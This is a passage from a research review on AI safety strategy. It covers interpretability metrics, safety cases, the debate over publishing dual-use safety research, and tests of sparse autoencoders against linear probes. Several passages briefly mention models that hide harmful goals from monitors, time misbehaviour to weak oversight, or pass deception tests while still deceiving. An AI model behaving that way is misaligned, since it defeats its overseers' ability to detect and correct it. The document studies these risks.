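Gao thinks basic research can have its own measures of progress. To check whether they understand a feature inside a model, researchers can write an explanation of when it becomes active, replace its real activity with the activity predicted from that explanation, and see whether the model performs as well as before. They can also test a circuit, the part of a network they believe produces a certain behaviour, by disabling everything outside it.

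There has been progress by these standards. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between tokens), each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is not quite fair, because Gao's team trained new models that were easier to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures Gao can think of.

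A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible. The commenter argues that AI models absorb more of the world's detail than anyone could hold in mind, and that even an answer to one narrow question might be wrong because of some structure elsewhere in the model. The commenter still wants this research to continue, partly because it is more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

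### When the metric displaces understanding

Google DeepMind wants to keep the tools of interpretability and judge them by their results on a task. One critic argued in 2026 that this is a trap, because researchers would have two goals, understanding the model and improving a measured result, and could achieve one without the other. A method may reduce deception without teaching anyone how the model works, and an explanation may be correct and important without beating a simple baseline on a safety task. Improvements in a metric are much easier to show than improvements in understanding, so metrics end up determining which projects continue.

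Interpretability is at a disadvantage against simple methods such as changing the prompt, because studying a model's internals takes extra work. The critic therefore expects interpretability researchers to make slower progress on the metric than they would with simpler methods, and to lose the freedom to pursue understanding for its own sake. The critic proposes that they commit to either improving the metric or pursuing understanding.

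The critic's example is a method in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. Its developers warn that the describing model could add its own inferences, such as reporting that the other model was thinking about being tested when nothing in the activity showed this. They also cannot tell which part of the activity led to a given description. The critic concludes that the method fails as an explanation and may be unreliable as a safety check.

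This shows the limits of one method, but it does not show that a metric drew its developers away from understanding. That would require knowing which projects researchers abandoned after losing to a baseline, and what those projects might have found. Google DeepMind's rules also leave more room for understanding than the critic suggests, since an explanation does not have to beat a baseline. Researchers may still feel pressure to favor measurable results, because they can report a lower rate of deception in a single number but may need years to show that an insight was important.

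*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a response to both Google DeepMind and Gao, argues that each side is right about something important but is also missing something. It agrees with the pragmatists that research needs to stay close to real behaviour and data.

### What nuclear engineers can calculate

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* argues that nobody can yet make a strong safety case for very capable AI, because the underlying science does not exist. It compares this to estimating a reactor's risk without knowing any nuclear physics.

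In the United States, according to the essay, the designers of a new reactor must show that the theoretical frequency of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per year. Experience alone could hardly establish this. If accidents happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T years of operation is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is below 1 in 10,000, one would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident:

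e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3/λ = 30,000

Engineers calculate the frequency instead. They list the events that could start an accident, and for each one they draw a tree of what follows if each safety system works or fails. The frequency of one path through the tree is

f × p₁ × p₂

where f is how often the starting event happens, p₁ is the chance that one safety system then fails, and p₂ is the chance that the next one fails as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators fail in 1 such case out of 200, and its emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 50. The result is 0.05 × 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.000005 per year, or once in 200,000 years. Engineers add up all the paths that end in core damage, estimate the uncertainty and compare the total with the limit. An official guide, NUREG/CR-2300, specifies which techniques, assumptions and approximations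 they may use.

This works because engineers can use physics to work out what happens at each branch, such as how fast the fuel heats up once cooling stops. AI developers have nothing similar. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the report independently. It also reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

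Outside reviewers can find weak points in an argument, but they cannot supply missing probabilities. To fill in a tree like the one for the reactor, Anthropic would need to know how likely a model is to have a harmful goal, and how likely monitoring is to miss a model that is trying to hide one. The branches are also harder to combine, because a model might wait until monitoring was weak, whereas a reactor's emergency cooling cannot time its failure for when the generators are down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the lack of understanding of AI systems essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

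This argument holds only if society needs a strong guarantee before it allows very capable AI, and a science of AI can provide one. A risk estimate covers only the failures included in the calculation, and even nuclear physicists have sometimes failed to predict what mattered. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the bomb as almost inert. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

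The best practical reply is that some safety cases need little theory. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a disaster, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is trustworthy. Ordinary tests can support the first argument, whatever the model's goals. As models become more capable, that argument becomes harder to defend, and developers have to rely more on safeguards and trustworthiness. The lack of a science matters most for these two arguments, because a capable model could hide what the tests are meant to detect.

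### Use-inspired basic research

The essay proposes a compromise between theory and practical work that it takes from Donald Stokes. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), Stokes argued that people hold back science when they treat basic and applied research as rivals. He asked separately whether researchers seek fundamental understanding and whether they aim at practical use. Niels Bohr sought understanding in his work on the atom, Thomas Edison aimed at practical use in his inventions, and Louis Pasteur did both in his work on microbes. Stokes wanted governments to support work like Pasteur's.

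The essay suggests that the intended use of basic research in AI safety should be a future safety case. Applied researchers would try to write one and identify the steps they could not support, and basic researchers would study those gaps. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe because it behaved well in tests. This assumes that the model will behave the same way in real use, which evaluation awareness gives reason to doubt. Basic researchers would then study how training shapes behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which is the science of generalisation that Hubinger wants. The Alignment Research Center's work on rare events would also fit this approach.

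Unlike a proxy task, a question chosen in this way does not require researchers to show a result on a current model within weeks, as long as the answer would help complete the safety case.

The essay takes its model of cooperation from the Second World War, when theoretical physicists and radio engineers worked together on transmitters. The physicists' theory helped the engineers design microwave circuits. The physicists picked up the engineers' habit of thinking in terms of inputs and outputs, which later influenced their work on quantum electrodynamics. Each group kept its own interests. Similar cooperation might be harder to arrange with agent foundations, which the essay describes as largely opaque to applied researchers. According to the essay, someone would first have to translate that work for them.

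A transmitter, however, was a definite object that both groups could examine. The essay leaves the details of its safety cases to future work and admits that strong ones for advanced AI are still hypothetical. Until someone writes a reasonably specific safety case, researchers could present almost any project as filling a gap.

The compromise does not fully meet Ngo's objection either. He lists safety cases among the work that does not even aim to solve alignment, and a researcher doing work as basic as Newton's could not name a safety case that depends on it. The essay does leave some room for such research, because it expects some projects to move far from their original purpose and encourages researchers to follow them.

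## The case for publishing less safety research

Some people want researchers to publish less AI safety work because they think much of it is dual-use, meaning it can serve safety but can also make AI more capable or easier to misuse. They are outnumbered by people who want more experiments or more theory, who mostly assume that researchers will publish what they find.

People who favor publishing less safety research worry most about practical results. A chatbot that makes things up is hard to sell, so a method that makes it more honest also makes it more profitable, and the profits can pay for more powerful models. Publishing safety tests carries a different risk. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan point out in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) that developers could train their models to pass a published test for deception, and the models might still deceive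 people in ways the test did not cover. People who favor publishing less would keep some tests private for later use.

### The argument for near-total secrecy

A 2024 LessWrong post made the most sweeping version of the argument, urging people to stop publishing ideas and research about AI altogether. Its writer sees alignment as a race in which all that matters is whether alignment researchers succeed before somebody builds a superintelligence that nobody can control. On this view, a result is worth publishing only if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities.

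One writer thinks publishing safety research almost never helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. Far more people work on capabilities, with far more money, and building any superintelligence is easier than building an aligned one. Even interpretability findings would mostly help companies such as OpenAI go faster. The writer also rejects the excuses that one person's contribution is too small to matter and that an idea is already public, since drawing more attention to a public idea can still do harm. Alignment researchers would find it harder to work without talking openly, but the writer prefers this to the present situation. Because there was no good system for sharing research privately, the writer advised researchers to keep it to themselves.

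The post gives little evidence that published safety research has helped capabilities so much. Chan made this objection in a long reply. He thought very few advances in capabilities, if any, had come from alignment work, and that a few clear examples would have been more persuasive. He also thought the post overrated ideas, because most of the work in AI research is in the experiments that show which ideas are right, and capabilities researchers tend to ignore ideas that lack them. But applied results come with experiments already done, so this second argument supports publishing speculative theory more than it supports publishing practical work.

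### MIRI's private research

Nate Soares (2018) had already announced in *2018 update* that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

The research aimed at what MIRI calls deconfusion, which means making concepts such as optimisation clear enough that people can reason about them without talking nonsense. Soares could not tell in advance whether success would speed up AI, and he explained why with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which keeps rounding errors under control but does not make the calculation faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot recognise a picture of a cat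 by itself, but it was central to the development of machine learning. A discovery of that kind might speed up AI years later, in ways nobody had foreseen.

The worry was also getting in the way of research. MIRI's researchers noticed that they shied away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. The new policy let them discuss an idea with colleagues and consider its dangers before telling anyone else. Soares also doubted that outsiders would miss much. He compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electromagnetism, which most scientists could skip once James Clerk Maxwell had put the physics into a few equations. Still, he expected the policy to make it substantially harder for MIRI to recruit people, raise money and get scientific feedback.

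Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the private project its leaders had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project was a search for new foundations for AI that did not depend on present training methods. Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Most of MIRI's other research was still private by default, but it published some, including a theory of how to reason when every hypothesis one has considered may be false. MIRI has since moved its main effort to policy and public communication, which have to be done openly to work.

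The failure does not prove that secrecy was a mistake, since the problem was very hard and public projects fail too. But outsiders could not look for flaws during the work, and without the technical details they cannot tell which of Soares's three explanations is right.

### How human feedback helped to sell chatbots

Both sides often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers people prefer. Usually a second model learns to predict those preferences and scores the answers during training.

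In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw human judgement of an AI's actions as the simplest plausible basis for alignment. He expected it to fail when people could no longer judge the consequences, and he wanted researchers to work on that problem. But most of those he talked to thought human feedback was too expensive to use at all, so they had no interest in its deeper flaws. He therefore set out to get the basic version working first.

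The same method, training on human feedback, helped make chatbots usable. A language model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it, and earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive things. Human feedback gave developers a flexible way to correct both problems. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release.

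In the discussion of Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, mostly thanks to RLHF. Christiano replied that it mattered much more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT as a conversational assistant and released it in a way that let many more people try it, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought OpenAI could have had much the same effect by training the model on examples of good conversations instead.

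Habryka and Christiano turned out to disagree less than it first seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI that year at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would have added 2–5%, which Christiano could accept. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, and that his own work at OpenAI had brought it forward by perhaps a few days. Habryka thought the extra money did more harm than most AI investment because more of it went directly towards AGI. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

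The evidence about RLHF itself is limited. OpenAI had released two similar versions of GPT-3, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with RLHF. The comparisons Christiano had seen showed a real but modest difference, and OpenAI might have changed other things at the same time. Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was often hostile to users in early 2023, as an example of what happens without RLHF, but that example relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

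If other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano's defence assumes, his work did little harm but may also have done little good. He replied that doing something sooner and in a different way still matters. Researchers can now study how models mislead the people who rate them, which was mostly speculation before anyone had built such systems. The net effect depends on whether safety researchers gained more from their early start than the world lost by having less time, and nobody has measured either.

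### Weighing the gain against the harm

The decision to publish can be written as a comparison. Let p₁ be the chance that a result helps safety research and m₁ the months of progress it would add. Let p₂ and m₂ be the same for capabilities, and let w be the harm of one month of capability progress divided by the benefit of one month of safety progress. Publishing does more good than harm if

p₁ × m₁ > w × p₂ × m₂

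Suppose a new training method has a 50% chance of adding 2 months of safety progress and a 20% chance of adding 1 month of capability progress (these numbers are invented).

| Weight on capability progress | Expected safety gain | Weighted capability harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 3 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 | Publish |
| 10 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 10 × 0.2 × 1 = 2.0 | Withhold |

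The decision about whether to publish changes at a weight of 5. Two researchers could agree about everything the method does and still disagree about publishing it, and much of the dispute is about what this weight should be.

Christiano proposed a similar calculation for the whole field in a comment on a post by the AI safety start-up Conjecture. He guessed that the weight was about 10 in 2023, because a month of faster AI progress takes a month away from everything that could reduce the risk, including new laws and institutions, while a month of safety research adds to only one of them. He thought the weight had been much lower in earlier years, when there was little useful preparation, and would rise as the world began to respond.

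He also guessed that 1–10% of AI researchers worked on safety, and that they accidentally sped up capabilities about a tenth as much as they could have on purpose. At 10%, a month of safety progress would bring 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 months of capability progress, or about seven hours. With a weight of 10, the harm would cancel a tenth of the benefit. At 1%, it would cancel a hundredth, which was closer to his own view after other corrections.

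Christiano thought the most important disagreement was about how much safety research accidentally speeds up capabilities, not how much weight to give that speed-up. If safety researchers helped capabilities as much as full-time capabilities researchers do, the harm would cancel 10–100% of the benefit. Some people think good alignment work helps capabilities ten times as much, in which case the harm would at least equal the benefit. RLHF is the best evidence for a high figure, but it is a single case that people chose because its effects were unusually large.

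Conjecture (2023), in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, argues that such estimates miss how early progress compounds. Rohin Shah answered with the mathematics of exponential growth. Suppose that capability C doubles every year, so that C(t) = C₀ × 2ᵗ, and that a discovery raises it by 1%. Any later threshold then arrives earlier by

log₂(1.01) ≈ 0.014 years, or about five days

Shah is right about this model, in which it makes no difference whether the discovery comes this year or in ten years. But a discovery that sped up capability growth, for example by attracting investors, would do more harm the earlier it came, which is why the argument about ChatGPT and investment matters so much.

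Christiano thinks withholding a method can also cause a sudden jump later, because people underestimate what AI can do and progress speeds up when they find out. He guessed that making AI look a year more advanced would bring powerful AI only half a year closer, because other steps, such as building more computing power, also take time. If safety research is worth twice as much per year when dangerous systems are near, the two effects cancel out. Conjecture replies that finding hidden abilities in existing models is another way of advancing capabilities, and that nobody can tell beforehand which abilities are safe to reveal.

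Estimating the numbers for a single paper is even harder. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few publications to account for most of the good and most of the harm. A researcher who has published five minor findings without trouble has learned little about whether a major one would be safe. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* (2023) tried to adapt Christiano's calculation to individual papers, but its author admitted that reliable numbers were almost impossible to find, and later took a less cautious view. Neel Nanda had objected that newcomers are very unlikely to produce anything dangerous in their first projects, and that warning them about it makes them anxious and drives them away.

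### What secrecy costs

The calculation also has to include what safety research loses when people stop sharing it. A commenter on the 2024 post assumed that capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by at least ten to one, and that secrecy would halve the speed of safety research. On those assumptions, a year of secrecy would set safety back by six months and delay capabilities by at most 1.2 months, even if safety researchers had been helping capabilities as much as full-time capabilities researchers do.

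This argument also depends on the weight. At a weight of 10, a delay of 1.2 months is worth 12 months of safety research, and secrecy is the better choice. If the accidental speed-up is only a tenth as large, as Christiano guessed, the delay is worth 1.2 months of safety research, and secrecy is much the worse choice. The halving is an invented figure, but the loss could well be large because secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Researchers take more care over work that others will read, and outsiders can test it and point out flaws. A method that seems to make models safe but does not is dangerous in itself, especially if the few people who know about it all trust it.

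Secrecy also keeps people out of the field. People without connections get noticed by publishing, and academics need publications to make a career. Hobbhahn and Chan add that outsiders may never learn that the field exists. This matters a great deal if alignment needs many people to combine partial solutions, but less if a few exceptional researchers will make the important discoveries, as MIRI's policy more or less assumed.

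Another common reply is that large companies will find the same ideas anyway. They have more staff and computing power, so silence might delay them only briefly while cutting off everyone else. Conjecture warns against assuming this, because what seems obvious to one researcher may not be obvious to others, and relatively few people work at the cutting edge. Even if someone else would publish soon, a researcher could wait for them. The reply is stronger for a small improvement that many groups are pursuing than for a basic insight that nobody else is close to.

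Sharing results only within a trusted group would avoid some of these problems. Hobbhahn and Chan quote Soares, who would like a large interpretability community whose members share research freely with each other but not with outsiders, and promise not to use it to advance capabilities. This would be hard to maintain, because several leading interpretability teams work at companies that build advanced AI, and a group large enough to make fast progress would probably leak. Chan suggested in 2024 that small teams of researchers who trust one another should share work among themselves, consider its dangers, and then release it in stages.

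### The comparison with software flaws

Computer security researchers have long handled a similar problem by telling a program's maker about a flaw first, allowing time for a fix, and then telling the public. People who favoured openness in AI borrowed this reasoning in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. They argued that attackers could build their own version and that defenders needed to study the danger.

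*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why openness works for software. Programmers can often fix a flaw completely within weeks, and updates reach most users automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves, so they learn little from the announcement. Where these conditions don't hold, publication can help attackers more. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used in hotels and offices. The only complete remedy was to replace the system in each building, and locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible.

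Many misuses of AI exploit weaknesses that, like flaws in physical locks, are hard to fix. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, relying on people's habit of recognising one another by voice. No software update can remove that habit, and losing it would be harmful. Software that detects AI-generated speech or text may help, but publishing a detector can also help people evade it, and using one on every phone call would mean constant surveillance.

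Suppose a researcher finds a way around the safeguards of a chatbot that runs only on its developer's computers. Warning the developer privately before publishing makes sense in this case, because the developer can update the chatbot for everyone at once. It makes less sense for a model that anyone can download, because old copies remain in use. If the concern is that publication would speed up AI progress, there is no fix to prepare during the delay.

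Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the wider benefits of open science, so they do not judge whether publication is harmful overall. They also reject the excuse that somebody else would publish anyway, because every group could use it. They would rather researchers ask what they would want the whole field to do.

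### Staged and partial release

Researchers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) distinguish three decisions: what to release, when, and to whom.

Different parts of a project help different people. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication matters most to people who can use a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves.

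| What researchers release | Who gains most |
|---|---|
| The scientific idea | Skilled groups that had not quite found it |
| The code | Less skilled groups, since skilled ones can rebuild it from the paper |
| The trained model | Groups that cannot afford to train their own |

What to withhold therefore depends on the danger. Withholding code and trained models can hinder small-time criminals, but it does little to slow a leading AI company, which needs only the idea. Someone who mainly fears faster AI progress would have to withhold the idea itself, which is the part of a paper that other safety researchers most want to read.

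OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, with larger versions following over several months. In the meantime, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that the delay was pointless. They showed that people with modest resources could copy the model, but the delay could still have hindered the many would-be misusers who had less skill than they did. A delay helps most when someone uses the time to prepare a defence.

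Hobbhahn and Chan focus on the audience. Researchers can send a document to a few trusted colleagues, post it on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, put it on arXiv, or submit it to a conference. Each step usually reaches more people, a smaller proportion of whom care about alignment, although a popular social media thread can change that order. Because publication is irreversible, Hobbhahn and Chan advise starting with a small audience for anything that reveals something basic about how neural networks work. They see less risk in methods that only detect something, such as probes, and very little in another example of a known phenomenon. By this standard, researchers could publish many practical interpretability tools straight away.

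A company that withholds a result because it could be misused may also have commercial reasons for doing so. Whittlestone and Ovadya worry that secrecy could concentrate power in a few rich companies and countries. They suggest independent institutions and agreed procedures, like those that classify dangerous microbes. They would also like researchers to assess the risks before starting a project. Nanda thinks the choice of project matters more than the decision to publish, because research that would do harm if published was probably not worth doing.

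## Do tests on present models show which methods work?

The history of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best evidence on whether tests on present models can show which methods are worth developing. Interpretability researchers worked heavily on SAEs from 2023 onwards, but few checked whether SAEs beat simpler methods on practical tasks. Two groups did so in 2025 and found that the simpler methods mostly performed better.

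### How SAEs and linear probes work

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of a few thousand numbers, called its internal activity x. Many researchers think that concepts correspond to directions, which are patterns across the whole list, and that a model has far more directions than the list has numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network used to find these directions.

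The SAE's encoder turns x into a much longer list f, with one entry for each feature, and sets the weak entries to zero. Its decoder then adds up the directions of the features that remain, each in proportion to its strength, to produce an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E, D, b and c are learned, and σ is the function that removes weak entries. Training tries to make the following sum small:

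|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the SAE for using many features at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the SAE should learn. After training, researchers read the text that activates a feature most strongly and guess what the feature stands for.

With a linear probe, researchers choose the concept first. They collect examples with and without, say, harmful intent, and the probe calculates

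p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + a))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant a until p is close to 1 for the harmful examples and close to 0 for the harmless ones, which produces one direction for one concept.

Researchers can also train a probe on SAE features. They pass x through the encoder and keep only the k features whose average activity differs most between the two sets of examples. They hoped that such a probe would rely on a few meaningful concepts, whereas an ordinary probe can use any pattern in thousands of numbers, including accidental ones.

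### What a reconstruction score leaves out

Nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so researchers could not check an SAE's features against one. They mostly compared SAEs by reconstruction error, which weights all variation in the activity equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an SAE recovers 95% of the variation in x, and that the direction for harmful intent accounts for 1% of the variation. The SAE could lose that direction and still recover 95%.

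Scores for how readable the features are can mislead too. Usually a language model writes a description of each feature, researchers check how well the description predicts the feature's activity on new text, and they average the results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an extreme case in which this fails. An SAE could reconstruct x perfectly with a small set of unreadable features, and also have a vast number of features that each recognise one pair of tokens. The token-pair features would give it an excellent average score, even though the features that reconstruct x are unreadable. The team recommends weighting each feature by how often it is active.

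Better scores also did little to improve practical performance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) built probes on eight types of SAE released between October 2023 and December 2024, several of which were designed to improve reconstruction. The newer types gave slightly better probes, but the results varied too much for the trend to be statistically significant.

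### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with something as ambitious as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. In March 2025 the team reported a test of this on Gemma 2 9B, an open model. The task was to detect prompts in which the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model complied.

The team used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 of the same kind for validation, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples from different sources. It expected SAEs to show an advantage on the out-of-distribution set. A probe may learn a spurious correlation, a pattern that separates harmful from harmless prompts in one dataset but not elsewhere, and only testing on a different kind of data reveals this. To make the task harder, the team gave some harmful prompts extra wording meant to bypass a model's safeguards.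 It made other prompts harmless but kept the alarming text, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The out-of-distribution set used types of wording absent from the training set.

The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

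| Method | Familiar kinds of prompt | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Probe on one SAE feature | Much worse; could not fit the training data | Worse, though the best came close in some cases |
| Probe on about 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ | 0.001–0.002 below the linear probe | 0.04–0.05 below the linear probe |

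The probes on SAE features thus did worst where the team had expected them to do best. The last row helps explain why. A probe that used x̂ instead of x performed almost as well on familiar prompts, but the gap was clearly larger on new ones, so the SAE had discarded some of the information that remains useful when the data change.

The original SAEs were trained on ordinary text rather than the model's own conversations, so they might have missed features that matter in chat. The team therefore trained new SAEs on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones. Both approaches helped by about the same amount, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

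This is good evidence that linear probes are the better choice for this task. It is weaker evidence about SAEs in general, partly because the linear probe was almost perfect, which left SAEs no room to do noticeably better. The team also couldn't tell why the SAEs did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal SAE would struggle, or these particular SAEs may have learned the concepts badly. In hindsight, the team was no longer sure that a perfect SAE should have beaten the probe.

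### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues covered many more tasks. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether a person wrote a passage. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the central experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

The team tested whether SAEs would help a working researcher who has to choose a classifier. On each dataset, it trained five standard kinds of classifier, picked the one that did best on validation data, and measured that one on separate test data. It then repeated the process with probes on SAE features added to the options. If SAEs are useful, adding them should improve the test results. Picking on validation data avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test data.

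With plenty of clean data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then tried four difficult conditions where they expected SAEs to help more.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | As few as 2 training examples, up to 1,024 | No meaningful improvement |
| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% of examples in one class | No meaningful improvement |
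| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels at random | No improvement over a simple probe |
| A change in the data | 8 tasks with altered test examples, such as translations | Often worse than a simple probe |

In one easily diagnosed failure, a feature that recognised the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", fit the text people had looked at but was wrong as a general description.

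Some results at first favoured SAEs. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE probes in 2024, on a single dataset. They had taken each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token, where SAE probes beat the baselines on just 2.2% of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used the highest value, on 60 of their datasets, the share rose to 19.6%. But the SAE could now see the whole prompt and the baseline still could not. They therefore built a baseline that could:

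score = α₁(v·x₁) + α₂(v·x₂) + … + αₙ(v·xₙ)

Here xⱼ is the activity at token j, v is a learned direction, and the weights α add up to 1. A second learned direction determines the weights, so the probe can give more weight to the tokens that matter. The SAEs' share of wins fell to 8.7% when they were compared with this baseline and both methods could use either the last token or the whole prompt.

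Most of the SAEs' apparent advantage had come from comparing them with a weak baseline. A paper that stopped at the 19.6% result would have misled readers even though its measurements were accurate. A test can also make SAEs look worse than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues mention other researchers who got better results by tuning SAE probes further, though only in comparison with single-token baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues also call their own test a proxy, since an SAE could be a poor basis for probes but useful for something else.

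### What SAEs were still good for

Both groups found SAEs helpful for discovering faults in their data. In an early version of the Google DeepMind experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. This led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected this and other differences before the final comparison. The corrections also helped the linear probe, so the published scores understate what the SAEs contributed.

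Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a dataset of human and AI-written text. An SAE feature that distinguished the two fairly well was responding to punctuation, because the AI's texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones often ended in a space. They later found that an ordinary probe could reveal the same fault if they ran it over millions of tokens and read the passages that activated it most. SAEs were more convenient because public websites already offered labelled features.

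Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, argued in a discussion of the Google DeepMind results that people were drawing the wrong conclusion from them. In his view, the result counts against SAEs if an SAE reconstructs activity badly or another interpretability method does the same job better. If an ordinary classifier does the job better, the task did not need interpretability, and the result counts against interpretability as a whole. Marks treated linear probes as ordinary classifiers when researchers use them only to classify, since nobody has to understand the direction a probe finds. He also doubted that a perfect SAE would have performed best, because the experiment assumed that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few human concepts, and this may be untrue.

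Marks thought a fair test would use the fact that people can read the features. Suppose a classifier has learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender, and no available data separate the two. A researcher who can read the features can remove those about gender by hand. Marks and colleagues had done this in 2024. He later acknowledged that simply deleting certain words worked well on the same task, which made their result weaker evidence.

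Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar by asking a language model to discard features that seemed irrelevant to the task. On two datasets, this raised the AUC on altered examples by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than it had fallen when the data changed. Nanda, whose team did the Google DeepMind work, replied to Marks that harmful intent is a concept people care about, and that a large gap on it suggests that SAEs are failing to find the right concepts. Marks is right that we can't tell from the experiment whether the fault lies in SAEs or in the whole approach, but the distinction doesn't matter to someone choosing a safety monitor.

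### Whether the results justified moving on

Google DeepMind's team said it would give fundamental SAE research lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. It said its own experiment alone would not have justified this decision. Other researchers had found SAEs worse than baselines at removing knowledge from models and at steering their behaviour, and the clear successes were mostly in narrow settings, such as preventing a model from writing one kind of code.

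A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on having several results. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that SAEs are a major advance and that they are an ordinary tool. A major advance would still lose to baselines on 40% of tasks, and an ordinary tool would lose on 90%. After n losses, the chance that SAEs are a major advance is

0.4ⁿ / (0.4ⁿ + 0.9ⁿ)

This is about 31% after one loss and 4% after four. However, the formula assumes that the results are independent, and those of the two probing studies were not. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, which mainly used the same published collection of SAEs for Gemma, so a fault in that collection would have affected both. The real figure should lie between 4% and 31%.

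That justified putting less effort into improving reconstruction, which had taken up much of the work and brought little improvement on these tasks. It did not justify abandoning SAEs, and the team kept them for exploring unexplained behaviour, where nobody yet knows what to train a probe for. A few months later, an SAE feature was among the most useful tools in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

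*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach that some of the same researchers, including Kantamneni and Marks, later helped develop. One language model turns internal activity into a written description, and a second turns the description back into activity. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, as an SAE is. But the researchers also tested whether the descriptions helped an AI agent investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the descriptions did better than the baselines, and could succeed without access to the model's training data. Reconstruction can evidently be a reasonable training objective, provided that researchers use a different test to judge the result.

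### The return to neurons

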